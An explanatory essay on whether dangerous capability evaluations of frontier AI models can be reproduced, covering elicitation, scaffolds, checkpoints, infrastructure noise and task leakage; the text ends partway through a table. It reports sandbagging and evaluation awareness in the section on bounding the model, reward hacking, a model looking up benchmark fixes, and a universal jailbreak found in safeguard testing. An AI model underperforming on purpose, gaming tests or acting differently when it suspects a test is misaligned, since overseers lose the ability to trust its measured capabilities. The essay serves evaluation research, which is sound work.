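# Can Dangerous Capability Evaluations Be Replicated?

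## What these evaluations measure and what it means to repeat one

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") models run these tests, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research. Companies and institutes publish many of the results in model reports, or "system cards", which usually come out alongside a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such reports, describes the tests as a key component of the companies' safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

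Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

### How results bear on release

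A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. The developer tests a new model, compares the results with the threshold and decides whether its existing safeguards are enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies two premises behind this reasoning. One is that a model that does not show a capability under test probably cannot cause harm with it. The other is that weaker forms of a dangerous capability will appear before the dangerous form does, giving the developer time to prepare. Early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks explicitly discuss this safety buffer.

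Barnett and Thiergart doubt both premises. When a model completes a task, the evaluator knows that it can do at least that much. When it fails, the cause may be poor elicitation, meaning that the evaluator didn't draw out the model's best performance. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory bug) in a test called CyberSecEval 2. When another project, Naptime, put different software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them on repeated attempts. If a developer had set its threshold at 50%, the model would have scored well below it with the original setup and well above it with Naptime's.

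Anthropic made a judgement of this kind about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The company considered the model's hacking ability so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

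### One task from start to finish

AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours.

A run, meaning one complete attempt by the model, begins with instructions to attack. The model can only write text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it on a computer inside the simulation, and the model reads the output before writing the next command. This common pattern of alternating reasoning and action is called ReAct. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at AISI, describes the method for later runs of the same task. When the record of a run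 grows too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary written by the model. The model learns whether it has completed the whole task, but gets no signal of partial progress. A run ends at the latest when the model has used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it may read and write, counted in tokens (short chunks of text).

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the task in three of ten runs and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Seven parts of the evaluation produce such figures.

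| Part | What it covers | In The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and its settings | An early version of Mythos Preview |
| Prompt | The instructions the model receives | A direction to attack the network |
| Scaffold | The software around the model | A ReAct loop with summaries of earlier work |
| Token budget | The most text the model may read and write in a run | 100 million tokens |
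| Task set | The problems the model attempts | One simulated network, 32 steps |
| Grader | The person, program or model that judges success | A count of the milestones reached |
| Analysis | The number of runs and the way of summarising them | Ten runs; completed runs and average steps |

Evaluations used to involve fewer of these choices. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier tests treated models like chatbots: the evaluator asked a question, the model answered, and someone judged the answer. Models now work through many steps with tools. A scaffold (OpenAI and many others say "harness") that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task that it never completes with a simpler scaffold.

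One model name can refer to several checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. After its first test of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs. The earlier one had finished three of ten, a difference that chance could produce with so few runs (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37). But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can change its estimates of what frontier models can do.

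The analysis can change the headline without a single new run. Mythos Preview's first ten attempts give a completion rate of 30%, but an average progress of 69%. Two other common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each run is independent and has a 30% chance of success, then for three runs

pass@3 = 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

pass^3 = 0.3³ ≈ 3%

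Pass@3 is the relevant measure when an attacker can try again after a failure, and pass^3 when the attack has to work every time.

Drawing a conclusion about the world from the score is a further step. The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test does not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

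Some evaluations take other forms. Question sets test a model's knowledge, for instance of laboratory work, by scoring its written answers. Human uplift trials compare how well people do a task with a model's help to how well they do it with existing tools, such as internet search.

### Three kinds of repeat

Definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" vary between fields. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the original data and code, and replicability as getting them from newly collected data. For capability evaluations, it helps to divide replication further into direct and conceptual replication.

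**Reproduction** means recomputing a reported result from the original transcripts, scores and code. A transcript is the full record of what the model read, wrote and did during a run. To reproduce the figure of 22 steps, an outsider would average the ten step counts, and could then read the transcripts to check whether the model reached each milestone. This catches errors in calculation and grading, but it cannot show whether ten new runs would give the same result. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* uses the term robustness for applying a different but justifiable analysis to the same data, such as counting completed runs instead of averaging steps.

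**Direct replication** means running the same tasks again with the same model, scaffold, budget and grader to find out whether the original result was a fluke. AISI's six completions in ten do not contradict its earlier three in ten, because the model had changed and the second result was therefore not a direct replication. Changing the tasks matters as much. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a published set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, into open-ended questions for its report on the model o3. Anyone who ran the published version and got a different score would have learned little about OpenAI's figure.

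No repeat of an experiment is identical to the original in every respect. Hudson (2021), in *Explicating Exact versus Conceptual Replication*, draws on the philosopher Edouard Machery's view that two experiments count as the same relative to a criterion, so only differences that matter under that criterion prevent the second from being a repeat. An experimenter may decide that the time of day is irrelevant. That assumption is riskier with an AI model, because a developer can change the system without changing its name.

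A more serious weakness of direct replication is that it repeats the original's mistakes. Hudson cites an effect from cognitive dissonance research that psychologists obtained many times, in different laboratories and over decades, but that turned out to be misleading because every repeat had the same design flaw. If a simulated network contained an unintended shortcut, a model could take it in every run, and the score would look very reliable.

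A **conceptual replication** tests the same claim about a capability with a different scaffold, budget or set of tasks. If the result holds, it is less likely to be an artefact of one setup. (Hudson uses the term more narrowly, for tests of the same theoretical idea with different variables.) A failure is harder to interpret. For example, the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so the result is little evidence either way about its ability to attack such equipment.

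*The role of replication studies in ecology* treats direct and conceptual replication as two ends of a continuum, where repeats at the direct end test whether the original finding is reliable and repeats at the conceptual end test how far it generalises. A run with the same model and tasks but a slightly newer scaffold lies somewhere between the two.

### The replication crisis and how far it applies

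Psychologists had to face these questions in the 2010s. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, published by the Open Science Collaboration in 2015, reported 100 replications by 270 contributors. They chose studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals and usually repeated the last experiment in each article. They used the original materials where available, asked the original authors to review their plans, and registered the plans publicly before running the studies. While 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, roughly one that would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect, only 36% of the replications did. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell by half, from 0.403 to 0.197. Small samples in the replications do not explain why so few were significant, since the Open Science Collaboration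 expected about 89 significant results based on the replications' statistical power.

The main suspected cause was how studies were selected for publication. Journals preferred positive findings, and many studies were small. A small study of a weak effect tends to reach significance only when chance exaggerates the effect, so a literature that publishes mainly significant results will overstate effects even if every researcher is honest. Researchers could make this worse by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked, or by leaving out conditions that the result depended on. The evidence is correlational but fits this explanation. Among original results with very strong statistical evidence (p below 0.001), 63% replicated, compared with 18% of those that had barely reached significance, while the teams' expertise made little difference. The collaboration also warned against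 treating each failure as proof that the original result was false, since an unnoticed difference in the sample or procedure could have changed the outcome.

A larger project has since found much the same outside psychology. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences (2026)* covers 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. Under the usual significance test, 49% of the papers replicated, but the figure ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen definitions of success. The popular explanations it lists are unreported negative results, small samples, unreliable measures, weak quality control and research practices that inflate positive findings.

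AI evaluators have at least as much freedom as those psychologists had. They choose the prompt, the scaffold, the budget and the definition of success, and can often see some results before settling the rest. They can also report results selectively. McCaslin and colleagues describe reports that give results only for models with safeguards in place, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. Psychologists were under pressure to report positive findings, but AI evaluators can face pressure in either direction, because a low score makes a release easier to justify and a high score advertises a powerful model. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims (2026)* argues that the problem is worst where the stakes are highest, because outsiders can check a benchmark score more easily than a claim that a model is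 safe enough. *Reproducibility (2025)*, a paper on AI governance, warns that irreproducible findings can foster overconfidence and so thwart efforts to govern AI.

Repeating an evaluation differs from repeating a psychology experiment in what it costs and how long it remains possible. A psychologist has to recruit new participants, whereas an evaluator with access to the model can start another run at once. Some runs are very cheap. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities (2026)* describes an experiment in which an agent developed a simple iPhone app for $25 worth of tokens, though waiting for the app store's review brought the total to about $1,000. Cyber tasks with budgets of 100 million tokens are not so cheap, but they need no new participants either.

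On the other hand, the psychologists could repeat experiments three to six years after publication because people were still available to take part. An AI developer may withdraw or replace a model within months. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such changes among the threats to research on AI, since they can make earlier results difficult or impossible to reproduce. Even with a detailed report, an outsider may be unable to repeat a test because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, the original may have used a private version of the model, a private scaffold or private tasks.

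## Deciding which claim the repeat should test

The same score can support several claims, and each needs a different repeat. If a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, its developer may conclude that it is better than a rival that solves 20%, that it can do something no earlier model could, or that it falls short of a capability threshold. Anyone repeating the evaluation has to know which claim they are testing before deciding what to hold constant. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to settle the purpose first, because the purpose shapes the choice of tasks, the scoring and the reporting.

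### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook sorts claims into three kinds, which differ mainly in how much elicitation they need through prompts, tools, budget or further training.

| Claim | Setup it calls for | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can complete tasks of a certain type | The strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, its cost, and why it is a credible proxy for the claimed capability |
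| Controlled comparison: system A outperforms system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set of scaffolds chosen in advance | The shared setup, its cost and its known limitations |
| Strength of safeguards: the protections around a model are sufficient against a certain attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker | The safeguards tested, the attack strategy and the budget |

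To repeat a controlled comparison, an evaluator has to rerun both systems. METR estimates "time horizons", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. When METR added tasks and moved to different evaluation software, it retested models under the new setup so that a change in the measurement would not look like a difference between models. The risk of confusing the two is considerable. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites a 2024 METR finding that elicitation made much more difference than model version on certain tasks.

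Testing safeguards means doing what a determined attacker would do. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a scaffold that applied the pattern throughout a conversation. Someone who repeated the test with simple prompts and was refused every time would have shown only that the safeguards resist simple prompts. However, OpenAI warns that a test with too large a budget can make an attack look more likely or more severe than it is.

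A score produced for one purpose can mislead when it is used for another. Running every model in the same scaffold makes a comparison fair, but if the scaffold lacks a feature that one model needs, the score understates what that model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always keeping the scoring criteria and graders the same, but adapting prompts and settings to the model when the aim is to find out what it can do. Someone testing a capability claim can therefore rewrite the prompt without making the test unfair, but using a more lenient grader would make the new score incomparable with the original.

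### Why a higher score and a lower score mean different things

Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network once, and the transcript shows no shortcut. Later failures are evidence about how often it succeeds, but they do not refute the claim that it can. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs. If its true success rate was 30%, the chance that ten new runs would all fail is about 3% (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). Ten failures would therefore be a good reason to suspect that the rate was lower or that something in the setup had changed, but the model would still have completed the attack three times.

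To overturn a claim that a model can do something, a critic has to show that the success was invalid. The model may have been reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. It may have seen the answer in its training data, or a person may have helped. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* reports that in its iPhone app experiment, the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials and a person had to step in. This disclosure lets readers judge how much of the result to credit to the agent.

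A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, so OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model succeeds in 5% of runs and each run costs $50, an attacker would need 20 runs on average, costing $1,000 in total. For some attackers that is cheap. If later runs keep failing, a claim about the success rate or the cost has to be revised, but a claim only that the model can do the task does not.

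A claim that a model cannot do something is much easier to refute, because a single repeat with better elicitation is enough. GPT-4 Turbo's low first score on buffer overflows was accurate for one setup, but the higher score under Naptime showed that it underestimated what the model could do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

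Developers nonetheless depend on absence claims. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) calls them "inability arguments" and says they were the main argument developers had used until then to show that their systems could not cause catastrophic harm. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations cannot support these claims, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's limit. By that standard, a second low score adds little. It does add something if the second team tried at least as hard as the first and used different methods, since both teams would then have had to miss any method that works.

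An absence claim can also fail because the tasks are too easy. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one, and METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement also drew on the trend across earlier models, information from Anthropic and mistakes METR had seen the model make, such as misreading nuanced instructions. In November METR (2026) thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain.

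Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a more formal absence claim. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its CB-2 threshold, which concerns whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The automated tests alone could not have supported that conclusion. One required the model to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and to design new ones, with two hours of tool use and a million tokens. It beat the 75th percentile of human participants on both parts. It did better on every measure when Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of earlier attempts by another model, so the first result did not show the most it could do.

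Anthropic relied more on experts who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely came up with new ideas and had poor strategic judgement, and none rated it as equal to a world-leading expert. Better prompts and scaffolds fixed some of its weaknesses, but not its lack of new ideas. However, most participants used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced than the final model's, and said that this modestly reduced its confidence. A second panel that also found the model weak would strengthen the claim only if it used the final model and put in at least as much effort. A team would refute the claim if it used the model to produce work as good as a leading specialist's.

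### Bounding people and bounding the model

A claim that a model lacks a capability has to specify who might elicit it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation.

**Human-bounding elicitation** puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could get from the model, for example by building a scaffold or fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). A "red team" stands in for the adversary. The argument for the limit is that the red team has more labour and skill than the adversary would. If 100 full-time contractors cannot get a model to do something dangerous, a lone terrorist probably cannot either.

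This comparison goes out of date as methods improve. Redwood notes that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the entire machine learning research community, which may discover much better scaffolds after the test. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can periodically rerun the evaluation with newer methods and respond to the results. It can no longer withdraw the model once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone has stolen them. A higher score in a repeat a year later may therefore reflect improvements in attackers' tools rather than poor work by the first team.

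**Generalization-bounding elicitation** puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do in deployment, in situations that did not arise in testing. The main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because a model that fails a test of dangerous skills on purpose might use those skills later. Skilled human testers are not enough to rule this out, since the model may not be trying.

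Redwood describes two ways to deal with sandbagging. The developer can argue that it is unlikely, for instance because the model's results fit the trend of earlier models. Or it can fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks, so that the training penalises underperformance, and then test it on others. The second method can fail if the model underperforms only on the tasks that matter most. If five of ten dangerous tasks are used for training and five for testing, a model that sandbags on only one test task would never be trained against it. Researchers can check the method by building models that underperform on purpose and seeing whether fine-tuning recovers the hidden ability, though a model that learned to sandbag without being built to might respond differently.

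Redwood's post doubted that models at the time were capable of such targeted sandbagging. That is less safe to assume now. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its deployment. The model answered correctly anyway, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment evaluation, compared with none in the control condition. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. These audits covered behaviour in general and do not show that the model hid any capabilities. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does.

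Outsiders need different access for each purpose. Skilled people with ordinary access to a model can test a claim about what misusers could do with it, provided that safeguards do not block the test. To test a claim about what the model might be hiding, they may need permission to fine-tune it.

### Stating the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should publish the assumptions behind their safety claims and justify them to outside experts. For a model that already exists, they list three:

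- The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- The test tasks are good proxies, so that a model that fails them could not do the dangerous task by another route.
- The evaluators have adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

If a developer cannot justify these, they argue, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests. They add assumptions for forecasts about future models, including that there will be a safety buffer. They also propose that regulators should be able to halt development when the justifications are inadequate. This rule would be severe, because they say nobody yet knows how to justify full elicitation for a model that might act autonomously. Redwood is less pessimistic and treats how well elicitation works as a messy empirical question.

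Even without the regulatory proposal, a list of assumptions is useful to anyone planning a repeat, because each assumption can be tested separately. A higher score from a better scaffold undermines the third assumption. A model that fails the test tasks but does the dangerous task another way undermines the second, and rerunning the original tasks would never reveal this. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns cyberattacks, similarly requires a developer to explain why each evaluation is sufficient evidence that the system cannot do the task.

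Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes fairly close to this format. Its section on misaligned models consists of numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. It then lists limitations, one of which is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

### An example with 40 tasks

In an invented example, a developer runs a model once on each of 40 cyber tasks, and the model solves 12 (30%). The developer has set its capability threshold at 20 tasks (50%) solved with one run each. It concludes that the model is below the threshold and releases it without extra safeguards.

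The developer observed only that the model solved 12 tasks with a particular prompt, scaffold and token budget. Its decision depends on a broader absence claim, which in full would be:

*No attacker of the kind we are concerned about, using any prompt, scaffold and budget within their reach, could get this model to solve half of these tasks.*

Suppose an outside team gives the same model a better scaffold, one that such attackers could also build, and the model solves 24 tasks (60%) without shortcuts. This result refutes the absence claim, provided a check rules out luck. The original figure may still be accurate, and a direct replication with the old scaffold might well give 12 again. If the model solves 16 tasks with the better scaffold, the result does not refute the claim, but it reduces the developer's margin from eight tasks to four. If the model solves only eight, the outside team's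 setup may have been worse.

Rereading the original transcripts could also undermine the claim, without any new runs. If the model refused to attempt 16 of the 28 tasks it failed, then it solved 12 of the 24 it tried. The developer could no longer count the refusals as evidence of inability, although they would not prove that the model could have solved more tasks.

The claim also depends on whether attackers can retry. If the model has a 30% chance of solving each task, it would solve 51% of them on average with two attempts each (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). If it always solves the same 12 tasks and fails the other 28, a second attempt adds nothing. The developer cannot tell these cases apart with one run per task, so testing against a threshold meant to cover attackers who retry would need more runs.

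## Rebuilding the tested model and its environment

A direct replication starts with rebuilding the original model, environment and tasks, which outsiders can rarely match completely. Some of the resulting differences barely affect the score, but others change it by more than the gap between competing models.

### The model

Epoch AI traced part of the dispute over whether Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5 to a difference between two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. Some evaluators had tested only the early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The "April" version, which Anthropic gave to the organisations it was helping to secure their software, was much stronger.

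On AISI's simulated network, how GPT-5.5 compares with Claude Mythos depends on the Mythos checkpoint. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The early Mythos checkpoint also finished it in three, and the later one in six. Ten attempts per model are too few to settle the comparison, but Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index. On that index, the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend (3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months), although these margins of error overlap.

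Two reports can also use different names for the same checkpoint. The version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that METR tested in September 2026 appears as "Model 3 Early" in METR's separate report on AI research at Anthropic. A reader who didn't know this might count the two reports as evidence about two models.

Developers often let customers request a model by a general name (an alias) or by the name of a dated version. The alias points to whichever version the developer currently serves, so two evaluators who use it a month apart may unknowingly test different models. A dated name avoids this problem as long as the developer keeps that version running.

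The model's settings matter too. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and developers label the levels differently. McFadyen and colleagues used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, and allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call. A setting may also fail to take effect. In its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI describes running gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, on Amazon's Bedrock service through an intermediary called OpenRouter. The reasoning setting never reached Bedrock correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. An evaluator could have reported "high reasoning" in good faith and been wrong, so it helps to check how many reasoning tokens the model used. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores vary between runs even when the settings are identical and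 the temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) is zero.

Only the developer and its invited partners can use some versions of a model, most importantly those without safeguards. An outsider with ordinary access tests the model and its safeguards together, so refusals may lower the score. A high score can still refute a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability, but a low score is only weak evidence for that claim. Invited evaluators also face limits. METR (2026), for example, had access for ten business days for its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

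Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer replicate the evaluation directly. They can still recompute the figures from the transcripts, if the evaluators kept them, or test the same claim on a successor, though the successor's score would be little evidence of whether the original result was correct. Models with public weights don't have this problem, since anyone can keep a copy. But most evaluators rent access to such models from a hosting company, and the way the company runs the model can change the score.

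### The sandbox and the connection to the model

Evaluation results depend partly on the memory and processing power of the sandbox, the isolated environment where the model's commands run. Anthropic measured this in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least resources (p < 0.01), more than the usual gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

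ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's study, which compared six resource configurations on a Google cloud service and found two effects. Allowing up to three times the resources specified for each task mainly prevented spurious failures, such as those that occur when a program briefly exceeds its memory limit. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, while the improvement in the score was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.40). With still more resources, the agents began to solve tasks they could not solve before.

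An evaluator can correct for crashes by finding the affected runs and repeating them. But the amount of memory also changes what the test measures, because a model with more memory can use methods that would otherwise fail, such as installing large software packages. The right allocation therefore depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator estimating what an attacker could do should provide the hardware an attacker would have, while one comparing two models should give both the same hardware.

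Terminal-Bench is not a test of dangerous capabilities, but agents in cyber evaluations work in much the same way. In the earlier example with 40 cyber tasks, 6 points would be two or three tasks. The developer had a margin of eight, so that difference alone would not have changed its decision.

The versions of the programs in the sandbox also have to match. A hacking task usually depends on a particular flaw, so it may become impossible if someone rebuilds the sandbox with a newer version that fixes the flaw. Evaluators can avoid this by sharing a frozen copy of the whole sandbox instead of a list of what to install.

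Time limits are harder to reproduce, because the time a run takes depends on how fast the company hosting the model responds. A busy server can leave the model less time for the task. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each call to the model and reran every attempt that hit the limit, so slow responses did not count as failures.

Epoch AI's newsletter explains why published scores on the same benchmark differ. For example, popular software packages for running GPQA-Diamond, a simple test of 198 multiple-choice science questions, use different instructions and default temperatures, which range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain with so few questions. In tests where the model acts as an agent, the scaffold affected scores more than any other part of the benchmark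 setup.

In accessing the model, the choice of hosting company mattered most. Epoch AI ran several models with public weights through different companies, keeping everything else the same, and averaged four runs for each. Some companies rejected requests because they were too busy, some returned empty or incomplete answers, and some limited answers to a shorter length than they advertised. The companies also served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. This matters for dangerous capability evaluations in particular because they usually test new models. However, Epoch AI counted a question as failed if the errors continued after three retries, which it does not do for its regular results, so a careful evaluator should see smaller differences between companies.

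Even the format of the requests can affect a model's score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of agents that deal with simulated users, differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard chat interface that many companies support.

Faults do more damage in long runs. If a run needs 200 calls to the model and each has a 0.1% chance of an error that ends the run, about 18% of runs will end early (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). A model that would otherwise succeed in 30% of runs would succeed in about 25%. An evaluator could avoid most of this loss by using a scaffold that retries failed calls, or by discarding interrupted runs and starting again. Such restarts are routine. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation of about 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day but usually takes at least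 one or two weeks, partly because infrastructure breaks and tasks need fixing.

### The tasks

Evaluators who name the same benchmark may not have run the same tasks. When OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, it ran only 477 of the 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems. It also uses only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, which asks models to attack web applications with known flaws. A model that solved 17 of those 34 tasks would score 50%, but its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 42.5% to 57.5%.

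Developers also rewrite tasks. OpenAI made ProtocolQA open-ended, and so harder to pass by guessing. It also changed the setup of its capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Epoch AI's review of the evidence on Mythos Preview separates the results for o3 and earlier models, which used the original setup, from those for GPT-5 and later models, which used a "refactored" one. Plotting all the scores on one line would confuse progress in the models with the change in the test.

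Many evaluators keep their tasks private so that the answers do not end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from running the tests. METR has published about 15% of the tasks it uses to measure time horizons, and when it tests an open-weight model, it looks for a hosting company that will not keep data from the runs. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the public tasks to check whether those tasks were inflating its results. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

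A gap like this could be a sign that the model had seen the tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR found that the gap came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks that are all public. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of runs, compared with 0–50% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 is generally good at such optimisation problems, so METR suspects that the gap mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

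Answers can also leak while the test is running. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, examined transcripts from SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, and found that in 63% of its successful runs, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed access to the code's history and restricted the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score (0.63 × 87.1), but the score dropped by only 14, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Some of the 14 points may also reflect the loss of legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. With open internet access, the same model could score higher in a repeat test because people may have posted more solutions since the original.

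Some tasks are already faulty in the original evaluation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An evaluator replicating a test with broken tasks has to choose between repeating the original's mistakes and changing the test by fixing them.

### Keeping a series comparable when the setup changes

METR faced this choice with its time horizons. To estimate one, it first determines how long each task takes a skilled person, preferably by paying people to do it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model on every task several times and fits a curve for the probability of success:

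P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 1, its predicted success rate on one-hour tasks is 80%, so its 80% horizon is one hour. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

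In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated another 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removed and updated tasks had been confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, AISI's open-source equivalent.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the original series. Some of the others were no longer available, some were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend, and the oldest would have needed large changes to the scaffold. METR ran two models, a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models, but only with the old software.

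Because the tasks and the software changed at the same time, METR could not tell from a new estimate alone which change had moved the result. It therefore ran five models on the old tasks with both kinds of software, and three of those models on the new tasks with both. The 50% horizons for these three models under all four combinations appear below, in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
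|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
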